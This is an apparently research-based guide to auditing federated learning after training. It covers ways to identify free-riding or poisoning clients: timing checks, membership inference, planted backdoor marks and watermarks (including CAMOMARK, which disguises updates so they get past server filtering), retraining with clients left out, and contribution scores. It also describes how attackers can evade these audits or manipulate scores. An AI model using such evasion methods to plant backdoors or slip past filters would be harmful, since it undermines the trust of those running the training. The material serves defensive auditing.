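An honest client can also finish early if the settings let it stop before completing all the epochs, so the auditor should read the code before trusting the calculation. The auditor should also check that the client's numbers are consistent with each other. With batches of 100 images, five epochs over 10,000 images take 500 training steps. If the client reported 10,000 images but only 50 steps, at least one number is wrong. Outside records can help, such as the number of scans a hospital reported to its regulator.

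A free-rider that expects a timing check can wait before replying, so a normal turnaround isn't evidence that the client trained. It's harder to fake the right change in turnaround when the task changes. If the operator raised the number of epochs from 5 to 20 halfway through the run, a client that had been training for 25 seconds per round should then have taken 100. An unchanged turnaround would need an explanation.

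Finer comparisons of timing are unreliable. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) tested an audit that measures how long each client takes to process 16 secret examples, in order to find clients that spend extra time analysing the model for information about other clients' data. Comparing clients with each other worked only when network delays were steady, and flagged honest clients under realistic long-distance network conditions. Comparing each client with its own past replies avoided false alarms but missed the attackers.

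That audit looks for replies that are slightly too slow, whereas a free-rider's reply may be far too fast. Network delays only make replies later, so they can hide a free-rider but can't push an honest client's reply time below a correctly calculated minimum. Still, the result is a good reason not to accuse a client just for replying 20% faster than similar clients. A client's own record of its processor time would exclude network delays, but the client can forge it, as Kuehne-Schlinkert points out.

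The audit also requires each client to return a checksum of its result on the 16 secret examples. A correct checksum is reliable evidence that the client ran the model it received, but it doesn't show that the client trained on its own data, because a free-rider could process the secret examples correctly and skip its own 10,000.

### Asking the client for its training records

*Membership inference* tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. Models usually have a lower loss on their training examples than on similar new ones. An auditor can therefore ask a suspected free-rider for the records it says it used and check whether the final model has an unusually low loss on them.

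The client should hand over its complete list, and the auditor should pick the sample at random. Recasens and colleagues distinguish free-riders without data from "selfish" ones that have data but choose not to use it. A selfish free-rider can supply thousands of genuine records. It also has the final model, so if it chose the sample, it could offer the records on which the model has the lowest loss.

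The auditor then needs similar records that no client used. The best comparison is a random part of the client's own data, set aside before training. If the client set nothing aside, the auditor can use records created after the run ended, matched for diagnosis, equipment and patient age. But if the hospital bought a new scanner in the meantime, the model might do worse on the newer images even if it had never trained on the older ones.

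With $n$ records in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the losses, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} .$$

Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across records, and honest training lowers the loss on a client's records by 0.05 on average. With about 1,240 records in each group, a client that trained honestly has an 80% chance of showing a significant difference at the 5% level. One honest client in five would therefore fail to prove it trained, an error rate that would be acceptable in most statistical tests but not here. To reduce it to 1%, the auditor needs about 3,150 records in each group.

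Even that larger test often misses clients that exaggerate how many records they trained on. If a client trained on half the records it listed, the average difference would fall to 0.025, and the client would still pass more than 60% of the time. The auditor could check the size of the difference as well as its significance, but would need to know how large to expect it to be for an honest client.

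The difference in loss between used and unused records varies between runs. A model that generalises well may have almost the same loss on both, and later rounds may erase what it learned from a client that last took part in round 40. Strong client-level differential privacy limits the test further. The auditor should run the same test on clients that are known to have trained and whose amounts of data and participation were similar to the suspect's. If their records show a clear difference and the suspect's don't, the result is worth investigating. If nobody's records show a difference, the auditor can't conclude anything about the suspect from this test.

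A client can also pass after training in only some of the rounds it claims. If it trained for the first 20 rounds and then returned noise, its records may still be detectable as training data in the final model.

### What individual updates would reveal

FRIDA, a system by Recasens and colleagues, uses privacy attacks to detect free-riders during training. In each round, the server gives all clients the same 100 labelled examples, called canaries, and asks them to train on these after their own data. It then measures each client's model's loss on the canaries. A free-rider that skipped the training should have a higher loss than the others.

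In another version, the server calculates the update that each canary would produce and compares its direction with that of the client's actual update. It does the same for examples the client never received. If the client's update is no more similar to the canaries' updates than to those of the other examples, FRIDA flags the client.

FRIDA also has two methods that need no canaries and instead estimate the mix of classes in a client's data from the changes in the last layer of its model. An honest client's estimated mix should vary from round to round about as much as other clients' mixes. A free-rider's may vary too much or too little, depending on how it disguises its updates. Its estimated mix may also look like a blend of the global mix and an equal share of every class, because its update contains only old global changes and noise.

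All four methods need the individual updates. After training, the auditor can measure only the final model's loss on the canaries, which is the same for every client. It may be low even if one client skipped them all, because the others trained on them. In Recasens and colleagues' experiments, the canary loss of free-riders' models fell in the early rounds anyway, because the global model was improving. The estimated class mix of the final model also describes the clients only as a group.

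FRIDA's thresholds would also be too loose to support an accusation. Three of the methods flag any client whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average. If all clients were honest and their scores followed a normal distribution, about 32% would be flagged in every round. Recasens and colleagues chose this threshold as the best balance between detecting free-riders and avoiding false alarms. That balance suits a server that wants to exclude doubtful updates from a single round.

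The auditor may also want to know which client trained on a particular record. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2023) shows that a server can often identify the client by testing the record on each client's local model and choosing the client with the lowest loss. In one experiment, this identified the right client 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The method works because local models overfit to their own data, especially when the clients' data are non-IID. It requires each client's local model, gradients or predictions, so an auditor who has only the final model can't use it.

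### Public and copied data

Hu and colleagues point out that membership inference on the global model shows only that some client trained on a record. A free-rider can exploit this by claiming records that other clients used. For example, if several hospitals trained on the same public collection of X-rays, a free-rider that lists those X-rays will pass the test without having trained.

Only records unique to the suspect are useful evidence that it trained, so the auditor should compare the suspect's list with public datasets and the other clients' lists. Clients can provide a hash of each file (a short code that is the same for identical files) instead of revealing the images to each other. But cropping an image or saving it in another format changes the hash, so the auditor also needs to run a similarity check on the sampled records.

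If two clients claim the same private records, the auditor can't tell from the loss which one copied them. The original files may help, because medical images often contain the date, the scanner's serial number and the name of the institution. These details can be forged, but the auditor can check a few of them against the hospital's own systems.

Some clients do train, but on public or copied data that they claim is their own. They pass the timing check, and the model has learned from the records they submit. Whether this is free-riding depends on what they agreed to contribute. If a client promised 10,000 new scans and instead trained on a public collection, it did the computation, but the other clients could have downloaded the same data themselves.

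### Marks planted before training

The auditor can avoid the problem of shared records if each client trains on something unique, such as its own backdoor, which serves as a signature. Before training, the client chooses a secret trigger and a target class. It then plants the backdoor as an attacker would, by training on some examples marked with the trigger. After training, the client reveals the trigger and the class. The auditor adds the trigger to new inputs and counts how often the final model predicts that class.

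Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, tested such marks in a system called RISE. In split federated learning, each client runs only the first layers of the model and sends their output to the server, which runs the rest. With ten clients and CIFAR-10 images, the marks worked on 99.3% of triggered inputs on average. With 50 clients, they worked on about 94%.

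Tang and colleagues then tested the method on three honest clients and two free-riders. The passive free-rider reused the previous round's model and had no mark, so its declared trigger worked on almost 0% of inputs. The active free-rider used Neural Cleanse to search the model for a trigger it could present as its own, and the one it found worked on 18.5% of inputs. Both figures are shares of inputs, so they don't measure how often the method would catch a free-rider. Measuring that would require many more clients of both kinds.

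Detection also depends on the threshold for passing. A threshold of 50% would have caught both free-riders. But in another experiment, with a different network and 100 image classes, honest clients' marks worked on only 69.9% of inputs. When Tang and colleagues adapted an older marking method to the same kind of system, its marks' success rate fell to 31% with 50 clients on a dataset of clothing images. A 50% threshold would have wrongly flagged many honest clients using that method.

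A free-rider with more freedom might forge a better trigger than the one in this test, since a large enough change to the input can push even a clean model towards almost any class. The client should therefore register a hash of its trigger and target class with an independent party before training begins, so that it can't later replace them with a trigger it found in the finished model. The auditor should also try several new triggers of the same size and style to see how often they produce the declared class by chance.

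Finding a registered mark in the model shows that someone trained on the marked examples, but the auditor still needs the other checks to judge how much data the client used. The client could have trained on a few hundred marked examples and ignored the other 9,500, or asked another client to plant the mark for it. Registration also helps when the auditor scans the model for poisoning, because an unregistered mark would look exactly like an attack.

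Marks written directly into the parameters are even weaker evidence of training. In *FedCIP* (Liang and Wang, 2023), a method for tracing leaked models, the server assigns each client a separate region of the parameters, and the client writes a string of bits into that region. This works under secure aggregation because the marks don't overlap. But a free-rider could write its bits into the model it received and return the result without training.

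FedCIP also replaces its marks regularly, so that a leaked model can be traced to a particular period. If the operator of the example run replaced the marks after every round, the final model would contain only those of the ten clients that took part in round 100. The other clients' marks would be missing even if they had all trained in earlier rounds.

### When the server filters out the marks

Marked data can make an honest client's updates look unusual, and a server that rejects unusual updates may discard them. Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) tested this with language models in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*. The clients with marked data trained on text from a generator that used a secret key to favour certain words. After training, the global model tended to favour those words too. The researchers measured this preference with a p-value, the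 probability that a model not trained on the marked text would show a preference at least as strong.

In one experiment, two of 30 clients used marked text. When the server averaged all updates, the mark was detected with a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-24}$. The p-value rose to 0.28, too high to detect the mark, when the server instead used RandEigen, a robust rule that removes outlying updates. Across the main tests, the model's loss increased by at most 0.34%, which users would hardly notice.

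Huang and colleagues describe this as an attack by a dishonest server, but an honest operator might use the same rule to keep out poisoned updates. In one setting, nearly half the updates that the rule removed came from clients without marks. An auditor therefore needs to find out how the server combined updates before treating a missing mark as evidence of free-riding. The mark can also fail under ordinary averaging, without any filtering. In the smallest language model Huang and colleagues tested, with 70 million parameters, the p-value on one dataset was 0.17.

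The marked clients in these 2025 experiments shared a key, so the test could show that the group had contributed but couldn't identify individual clients. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2026) gives each client its own key and proposes CAMOMARK, a mark designed to survive filtering.

CAMOMARK makes the client's updates look more ordinary without changing the marked text. The client keeps a second copy of the model, which it trains on its normal data to estimate what an unmarked update would look like. It then adjusts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. Let $E$ be the adjusted embeddings, $E_0$ the originals, $g(E)$ the gradient they produce and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient from normal data. The client looks for embeddings that minimise

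$$\lVert g(E) - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(E, E_0)\big) .$$

The first term makes the update resemble an unmarked one. The second keeps the embeddings close to the original text so that the model still learns the mark. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each update then contains only a weak trace, but the traces point in a consistent direction and add up over the rounds.

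CAMOMARK was tested with 30 clients and a server that filtered updates with RandEigen. With two marked clients, each holding 3.3% of the data, the p-value for the language model Qwen was 0.018. Earlier marks had p-values between 0.31 and 0.53 on the same model and data with the same filter. With four marked clients, CAMOMARK's p-value fell to about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. The mark also usually survived further training on clean data, which matters if the operator has modified the model since the run ended.

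These results are encouraging for a client that wants to prove it took part, but they don't establish how often an honest client would fail. The published figures are medians over the marked clients, so even with a median of 0.018, some clients could be well above the 5% threshold. The researchers designed the mark to detect misuse of a client's data and didn't test it on free-riders. A free-rider could generate marked text from public prompts and train only on that. It would do some real training and pass the test without using its private data.

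## Repeating part of the training with the clients' help

A client can prove its participation with a mark only if it planted the mark before training. If nobody prepared for an audit but the clients are still reachable, the auditor can ask them to train again. The auditor chooses the conditions for each repeat and gets a new model from it, which makes it possible to test whether a backdoor depends on a particular client. The auditor can also ask clients to measure their own contributions, or collect new securely aggregated sums from small groups of clients.

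### Leaving out half the suspects

Suppose 20 hospitals trained a model together, and one of them planted a backdoor that the auditor has since found. The auditor has ten of the hospitals repeat the training with the same code and settings. They must start from the original run's initial parameters, or from a saved global model that doesn't yet respond to the trigger, because the final model already contains the backdoor. The auditor then adds the trigger to test inputs and counts how often the trigger works.

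If the trigger no longer works, the poisoner is among the ten absent hospitals; otherwise, it is among the ten that took part. Further repeats reduce the ten suspects to five, then at most three, at most two, and finally one. Five conclusive runs are therefore enough, whereas leaving out one hospital at a time could take 19.

Leaving out half the clients doubles the weight of the rest, which should make a remaining poisoner's backdoor easier to detect. General damage to accuracy is harder to trace this way, because a model trained on half the data will probably be worse whoever is missing. To trace such damage, the auditor has to leave out each half in turn and compare the two models, which doubles the number of runs.

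Even a perfect series of repeats shows only that the backdoor depends on a hospital's participation, not that the hospital planted it on purpose. The result would be the same if marks from the hospital's scanner had accidentally taught the model the trigger.

### Inconclusive runs and several poisoners

Two runs with the same clients rarely produce the same model, because the order of the training examples and the server's random choice of clients can differ. A backdoor that worked on 95% of triggered inputs in the original model might work on 40% in one repeat and 90% in the next.

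Suppose each run identifies the correct half 90% of the time, and errors are independent. All five steps are then correct only 59% of the time. If the auditor runs each step three times and takes the majority result, all five steps are correct about 87% of the time, using 15 runs in total. Running each step five times raises this to about 96% but takes 25 runs.

Finding several poisoners also takes more runs. There are 190 possible pairs among 20 clients, and seven yes-or-no results can distinguish only 128 possibilities, so finding two poisoners takes at least eight runs in the worst case. A simple procedure takes up to 12. The auditor finds one poisoner in five runs, leaves it out, and checks in a sixth whether the remaining 19 clients still produce the backdoor. If they do, the auditor repeats the search and the check.

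During this search, the auditor should bring back only clients that an earlier run has cleared. Suppose there is a poisoner in each half, but the auditor assumes there is only one. Leaving out the first half doesn't remove the backdoor, so the auditor suspects the second half and brings the first half back. The poisoner in the first half then causes the backdoor to appear in every later run, whichever other clients are left out, and the auditor can end up blaming an innocent client.

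Two poisoners might also be too weak to plant the backdoor when they are split between the halves. Both halves would then produce clean models, so the auditor should test each half at least once instead of assuming that a clean result for one means the other contains a poisoner.

### A malicious client can behave honestly in the repeat

The main weakness of retraining is that a malicious client can stop attacking during the repeat. A repeat that shows no attack therefore doesn't clear any client, and it can make an innocent one look guilty.

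Suppose client 17 planted the backdoor but trains honestly in every repeat. The auditor leaves out clients 1 to 10, gets a clean model, and concludes that one of those clients is the poisoner. Leaving out clients 1 to 5 also gives a clean model, and so does leaving out each smaller group. After five runs that all seemed conclusive, the auditor wrongly identifies client 1 as the poisoner.

The auditor should first repeat the training with all 20 clients to check that the backdoor returns. If it doesn't, the search can't begin. If it does, the auditor should mix more full repeats in with those that leave clients out, in case the attacker stops attacking later. Clients shouldn't know who is absent from a repeat, because an attacker that knew could frame a rival by behaving honestly only when that rival was absent. The server can hide who is absent by letting every client train and leaving some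 updates out of the average.

These precautions don't help if the attacker behaves honestly throughout the retraining. Unless each client cryptographically committed to its original updates, the auditor can't check that the client is repeating what it did before. Retraining is more reliable when the client causing the problem has no reason to hide it, for example a hospital that doesn't know someone has tampered with its data.

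A free-rider will also train properly while the auditor is watching, but the time this takes can be evidence against it. If a hospital replied within 18 seconds throughout the original run and needs 41 seconds in a supervised repeat with the same equipment, it has to explain the difference.

### Shapley values and leave-one-out scores

Contribution scores estimate how much each client helped or harmed the model. Operators mainly use them to divide rewards, but an auditor might look for a poisoner among the lowest scores. All the scores below are calculated from $v(S)$, the quality of a model when only the clients in group $S$ contribute to it, measured for example by its accuracy on test data.

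The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages what a client adds over every order in which the clients could join. For $N$ clients, client $i$ receives

$$\text{SV}(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}} ,$$

where the sum covers every group that doesn't contain $i$. Calculating it exactly by retraining requires a model for every possible group, or more than a million models for 20 clients. Approximations instead combine the saved updates from each round in different ways and test the results.

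The leave-one-out score makes a single comparison, between the model with all clients and the model without client $i$:

$$\text{LOO}(i) = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all except } i) .$$

Retraining without each client in turn takes 21 runs for 20 clients, including one run with all of them. This method can underrate clients with similar data. If two hospitals hold the same cases, removing either one changes little, so both get a low score.

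The choice of $v$ matters as much as the formula. To look for a backdoor, the auditor should measure resistance to the trigger instead of accuracy. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) scored clients by their effect on a model's tolerance of noisy data, resistance to manipulated inputs and fairness. These scores were largely independent, and no client did best on all three.

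### Scores that clients calculate themselves

Secure aggregation hides the updates that most Shapley approximations need. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores that use only models available to the server or to individual clients. Let $M_0$ be the global model before a round, $M$ the model after it, and $U_i$ client $i$'s update multiplied by its weight in the average. A client that knows $U_i$ can add it to $M_0$ to see what it would have achieved alone, or subtract it from $M$ to see what the others would have achieved without it.

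| Value | Who can calculate it | What must have survived |
|---|---|---|
| $v(M_0)$ and $v(M)$ | The server, or a client that received both models | Both global models |
| $v(M_0+U_i)$ | Only client $i$ | The earlier global model and the client's own update |
| $v(M-U_i)$ | Only client $i$ | The later global model and the client's own update |
| $v$ for other groups | Nobody, if the server saw only the total | Every update in the group |
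| $v$ after retraining | The server, with the clients' help | No old updates, but clients must train again |

An auditor who arrives after training therefore depends on clients having kept their updates. In the example run, round 100 offers the best chance, because the final model is $M$ for that round and the ten clients that took part all received $M_0$. If they kept $M_0$ and their updates, they can still calculate both values. For earlier rounds, somebody must also have kept the global model each round produced.

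The Fair-Private score averages the client's effect on the complete group and its effect on its own:

$$\alpha(i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(M)-v(M-U_i) + v(M_0+U_i)-v(M_0)\big], \qquad \text{FP}(i) = \frac{\alpha(i)}{\sum_j \alpha(j)}\,v(M) .$$

The client calculates $\alpha(i)$ and reports it, so a dishonest client can claim a better score. The Everybody-Else score tries to prevent this by using only reports from the other clients:

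$$\beta(i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{v(M)-v(M_0+U_j)}{(N-1)^2}, \qquad \gamma(i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{v(M-U_j)-v(M_0)}{(N-1)^2},$$

$$\text{EE}(i) = \frac{\beta(i)+\gamma(i)}{\sum_j [\beta(j)+\gamma(j)]}\,v(M) .$$

Each of the other clients compares groups that differ by other clients as well as client $i$. But client $i$ is in the larger group in every comparison, so the total mostly reflects client $i$'s contribution.

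Suppose hospitals A and B are honest and have similar data, while C is poisoning the model. The gains in accuracy over the starting model are as follows, in percentage points:

| Nobody | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | −3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The four methods then give these scores:

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 4.3 | 4.3 | −2.7 |
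| Leave-one-out | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Fair-Private | 4.2 | 4.2 | −2.3 |
| Everybody-Else | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Client C ranks last on all four scores. It damages every group it joins, yet its Everybody-Else score is positive, so a positive Everybody-Else score is not evidence that a client helped.

The two new scores are closely related. Rearranging the formulas gives

$$\beta(i)+\gamma(i) = \frac{2}{(N-1)^2}\Big[(N-1)\big(v(M)-v(M_0)\big) - \sum_j \alpha(j) + \alpha(i)\Big] .$$

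Only the last term differs between clients. If everyone reports honestly and both totals used for scaling are positive, the two scores rank the clients identically. Everybody-Else makes the differences between clients much smaller. With 20 clients whose $\alpha$ values add up to the total gain, a client that contributed nothing receives 4.99% of the total, compared with 5% for an average client. Small errors in the reports could easily reverse the ranking.

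Everybody-Else also protects less well against false reports than its design suggests. A client's reports aren't used to compute its own $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but they affect everyone else's, and this can change the client's own score because the scores are shares of a fixed total. If C reports the same values as A, all three hospitals receive a score of 2, so C's score more than doubles and C no longer ranks last.

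Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client can lower other clients' scores, and suggest replacing the sum with a median or checking for unusual reports. In their test with six clients, a single client's reports made up 13% to 31% of another client's score.

### How well the scores identify an attacker

When the reports are honest, both new scores approximate the Shapley value fairly well. In tests with nine clients on three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, the new scores had an average rank correlation of between 0.89 and 0.95 with a Shapley value approximated from each round's updates, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation for leave-one-out was between 0.55 and 0.82. With 15 clients, the correlations fell to between 0.84 and 0.87 for the new scores and between 0.43 and 0.68 for leave-one-out.

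The researchers also tested whether the scores could identify a single client that trained on wrong labels when the other clients were honest and had IID data. They repeated the experiment ten times and counted how often this client received the lowest score. Fair-Private and Everybody-Else did better than leave-one-out and nearly as well as the approximate Shapley value.

Ten repetitions are too few to support an accusation. Even a method that succeeded all ten times could have a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The test also gives no false positive rate, because some client always has the lowest score, even when every client is honest. The attacker in this test reported its values truthfully, which a real attacker might not do.

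Other experiments give more reason for doubt. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) trained models on CIFAR-10 with four honest clients and one that used wrong labels. They scored the clients with GTG, another approximation of the Shapley value, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows average scores when the server used FedAvg, Krum, or Zeno, which keeps the updates that perform best on trusted data.

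| Server's rule | Honest clients | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.191 to 0.222 | 0.192 |
| Krum | 0.194 to 0.207 | 0.198 |
| Zeno | 0.186 to 0.209 | 0.210 |

The attacker never had the lowest average score, and under Zeno it had the highest. The scores' standard deviations across repetitions were 0.03 to 0.06, far larger than the differences between most clients. A robust rule may prevent most of the attacker's damage, which leaves little for the score to detect.

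In another experiment, the share of random labels rose from 0% for the first client to 100% for the fifth. Under FedAvg, the fourth client, with 75% random labels, had the highest average score.

A score based on the direction of each client's update did much better. It gave the attacker the lowest average under all three rules, with little variation between repetitions. But Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found a directional score almost useless for approximating the Shapley ranking. The results may differ because their formula compares complete models, which share the same starting point and so point in nearly the same direction. The server can't calculate either score without the individual updates.

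Non-IID data can mislead the auditor too. Gao and colleagues, who had one client add synthetic examples to raise its score, also tested ordinary attacks on image models trained by ten clients. They chose the client that ranked last when all clients were honest, then gave it wrong labels. It ranked last again in only two of nine combinations of dataset and network, so accusing the lowest-scoring client would have been wrong in the other seven.

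### Scores that change with the server's settings

A client's score can change considerably even if its data and behaviour stay the same. *FEDRANDOM* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) compared eight ways of combining updates in 324 scenarios that varied the dataset, the division of data, the amount of local training and the random seed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a client's share of the total contribution typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points across methods.

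They propose choosing one of five methods at random in every round, repeating the whole run and averaging the scores. With 30 repeats per scenario, the standard deviation between runs on CIFAR-10 fell to between 0.3 and 1.1 points. Mixing the methods within each run probably explains much of this drop, because their effects partly cancel out.

More consistent scores aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each client's score with its share of the training data. On CIFAR-10, at least one client's average score was typically still 16 to 27 points away from that share. This baseline is questionable, since a large dataset with wrong labels may contribute less than a small clean one, but the gap is large enough that an auditor can't assume the averaged score is correct.

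An auditor who repeats training to score clients should use the server's original rule and settings, and should repeat the run several times to check whether the same client consistently ranks last. If other reasonable settings change which client ranks last, the score is too unstable to single out any client.

### Scores that clients can manipulate

Even when the server calculates the scores, clients can influence them through their updates. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration in which malicious clients with poor data raised their scores under five scoring methods while the model kept its accuracy. The six defences tested were inadequate.

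In later experiments by Gao and colleagues, manipulation moved the client that had ranked last of ten to between second and seventh across the nine combinations tested. In the largest change of rank, its share of the total contribution rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. The model's accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 points, so the server might not notice any damage.

Pejo and colleagues tested attacks in which a client manipulated its own score or another client's. With tabular data divided evenly among five clients, the attacker's leave-one-out score rose by about 2,100% on average when it manipulated several rounds, and its GTG score by 236%. The first percentage is so large because the original score was close to zero, and the absolute increase was only about 0.004.

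Lowering another client's score is more worrying for an audit, because it could make an innocent client look like the poisoner. With IID clients, manipulation over several rounds changed the victim's leave-one-out score by an average of 174% of its original value on a dataset of clothing images, but by only about 5% on the tabular data. The attacker's own score fell further than the victim's, and the model eventually became visibly worse, so this attack leaves traces. It also required access to the other clients' updates and part of the server's test data, which most attackers wouldn't have.

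The auditor can still use low scores to decide which clients to leave out first when retraining, but shouldn't clear any client of suspicion because of a high score.

### Estimating one client's update with FedAttr

*FedAttr* examines individual clients without asking them to score themselves. Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026) designed it to find out which clients trained a language model on watermarked documents without permission, which a test of the global model can't show.

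The method first estimates each client's update from sums over groups. Suppose the updates of clients A, B, C and D are the single numbers 5, 1, 2 and 3, and the server can see only sums. A, B and C add up to 8, while C and D add up to 5, a difference of 3. A, C and D add up to 10, while B and C add up to 3, a difference of 7. The average difference is 5, which is A's update.

In general, the server draws $Q$ random groups $U_q$ that contain client $i$ and $n$ others, and $Q$ random groups $V_q$ that contain $n$ clients but not $i$. If $S(W)$ is the sum of the updates from group $W$, the estimate is

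$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} S(U_q) - \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} S(V_q) .$$

The other clients' updates cancel out on average, but a single estimate usually contains some noise from them. The main experiment had ten clients, with $n = 5$ and $Q = 5$. For these values, the noise formula gives a variance about equal to the variance between the other clients' updates.

The next step is to score the estimate. The server sends it to the owner of the documents, who holds the secret key for detecting the watermark. The owner adds the estimate to the round's starting model $w$ and measures how much stronger the watermark becomes:

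$$z_i = \text{score}(w + \hat{\Delta}_i) - \text{score}(w) .$$

Subtracting the second score matters because the global model learned the watermark in earlier rounds. When the researchers skipped this step, they wrongly flagged at least 57% of innocent clients, even with access to the exact updates.

Finally, the owner combines the scores from $T$ rounds:

$$Z_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_i^{(t)} .$$

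A client that keeps using the watermarked documents builds up a high total, while random noise tends to cancel out. FedAttr flags a client if $Z_i$ exceeds 4.

Zhang and colleagues tested FedAttr by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.2-3B for five rounds. Three of the ten clients used watermarked documents, and all clients had IID data. FedAttr had a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% with two kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates.

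Each of these four results comes from three repetitions, with a total of nine guilty and 21 innocent clients. If the clients' results were independent, the true positive rate could be as low as 72% and the false positive rate as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. With strongly non-IID data, the true positive rate fell to 67%, and with even more uneven data, the false positive rate rose to 11%. Using two groups of each kind instead of five raised the false positive rate to 29%.

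More rounds can improve detection but may require a higher threshold. The average score of innocent clients in a single round stayed within 1.2 of zero. If an innocent client scored 1.2 in every round, its total would pass 4 after 12 rounds.

FedAttr also weakens the privacy that secure aggregation provides. The main experiment used 100 group sums in each of five rounds. Each round had only ten unknown updates, so a server that kept all the sums could almost certainly solve for every update exactly. The researchers prove a limit on what a single estimate reveals, but that limit doesn't cover the complete set of sums. Clients should know this before they agree to an audit.

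### Adding audit rounds after training

FedAttr needs group sums that the final model doesn't contain, so the auditor can't apply it to a finished run. The auditor could collect these sums by asking the clients to train for several more rounds. This should work if the clients still use the watermarked documents and follow the protocol, though it may be harder if the model has already learned the watermark so well that more training barely strengthens it. Starting the extra rounds from an earlier model would avoid that problem.

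Finding watermarked data is easier than finding an attacker, because the owner of the documents planted a known signal and holds its key, and a client may not know that its documents contain a watermark. Zhang and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol, but a client that knows it broke the licence could remove the documents before the audit rounds.

For a backdoor, the auditor could replace the watermark detector with a test of how often a reconstructed trigger works, and check whether each client's estimated update makes the trigger work more often. This could identify a hospital that is still unknowingly training on data someone else tampered with. FedAttr would miss an attacker that trains honestly during the audit rounds, because the attacker's updates would show no trace of the backdoor.

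## Deciding whether the evidence supports an accusation

The tests described so far give each client a score or a p-value, but the auditor still has to decide how bad a result must be to justify an accusation. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested FLTrust, a defence in which the server compares the direction of each client's update with that of an update it trusts. Among ten clients, the honest ones had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and the malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. FLTrust never excluded any of them, because every client's score was positive. A threshold of 0.33 would have separated the two sets of averages, but choosing it would have required already knowing which clients were malicious.

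### How many suspects are guilty

Suppose a run has 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious, and a test catches 90% of malicious clients but wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. It will flag 9 malicious clients and about 50 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the flagged clients are malicious.

The same test is more useful when the auditor knows that exactly one of ten organisations is a poisoner. On average it flags 0.9 guilty organisations and 0.45 innocent ones, so about 67% of those it flags are guilty. If it flags only one organisation, that organisation is guilty about 95% of the time, because a false accusation would require the test both to miss the poisoner and to flag an innocent organisation.

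Usually, however, the auditor only suspects that there is a poisoner. If there is an even chance that all ten organisations are innocent, the 95% falls to 62%.Con­firming that somebody poisoned the model before examining any client therefore improves the reliability of an accusation more than using a slightly better test.

### Combining several pieces of evidence

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence $E$ supports guilt. It is the probability of seeing $E$ if the client is guilty ($G$), divided by the probability of seeing it if the client is innocent ($I$). The auditor multiplies it by the odds of guilt before seeing the evidence:

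$$\frac{\Pr(G \mid E)}{\Pr(I \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(G)}{\Pr(I)} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid G)}{\Pr(E \mid I)} .$$

The test above has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. With 10 malicious clients among 1,000, the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which is again a probability of about 15%.

Now suppose that one of the 100 clients in the example run is a poisoner, and that three pieces of evidence point to the same client:

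| Evidence | Share of poisoners | Share of innocent clients | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation score among the worst 5% | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Many examples of the target class | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Login from an address previously used for abuse | 30% | 3% | 10 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 480. The odds rise from 1:99 to 480:99, which suggests an 83% chance that the client is guilty.

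This is correct only if the three signals are independent among innocent clients, and also among guilty ones. The participation score and the class match probably aren't, because a hospital with many examples of the target class can also have an unusual effect on the model. Of the 99 innocent clients, about 20 match the target class and 5 have a bad participation score. If the two signals were unrelated, about one innocent client would have both. Suppose simulated runs show four instead. The combined ratio for the two signals is then 48%/4%, or 12, rather than 48. The class match therefore adds no evidence beyond the participation score, and the probability of guilt is 55% instead of 83%.

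If the auditor can't measure how closely two signals are related, counting only the stronger one is a reasonable fallback. Repeating the same measurement doesn't solve the problem, because a small bias present in every round grows along with the evidence, as it does in the FedAttr method of Zhang and colleagues.

The percentages in the table are hypothetical. An auditor can estimate the first two from simulated runs, but few operators have enough confirmed attackers to estimate the third. It is better to try a range of values for the third and treat a conclusion that holds only for the highest value as unproven.

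### Shuffling client identities in the log

The permutation test described earlier shuffles the accuracy changes among the rounds to see how bad the worst client would look by chance. The auditor can also leave the accuracy log alone and shuffle the client identities in the participation log:

1. Calculate each client's score, divide it by its standard error, and note the worst result.
2. In every round, replace the ten clients in the log with ten drawn at random from those that were available.
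3. Recalculate all the scores and note the worst again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 9,999 times.

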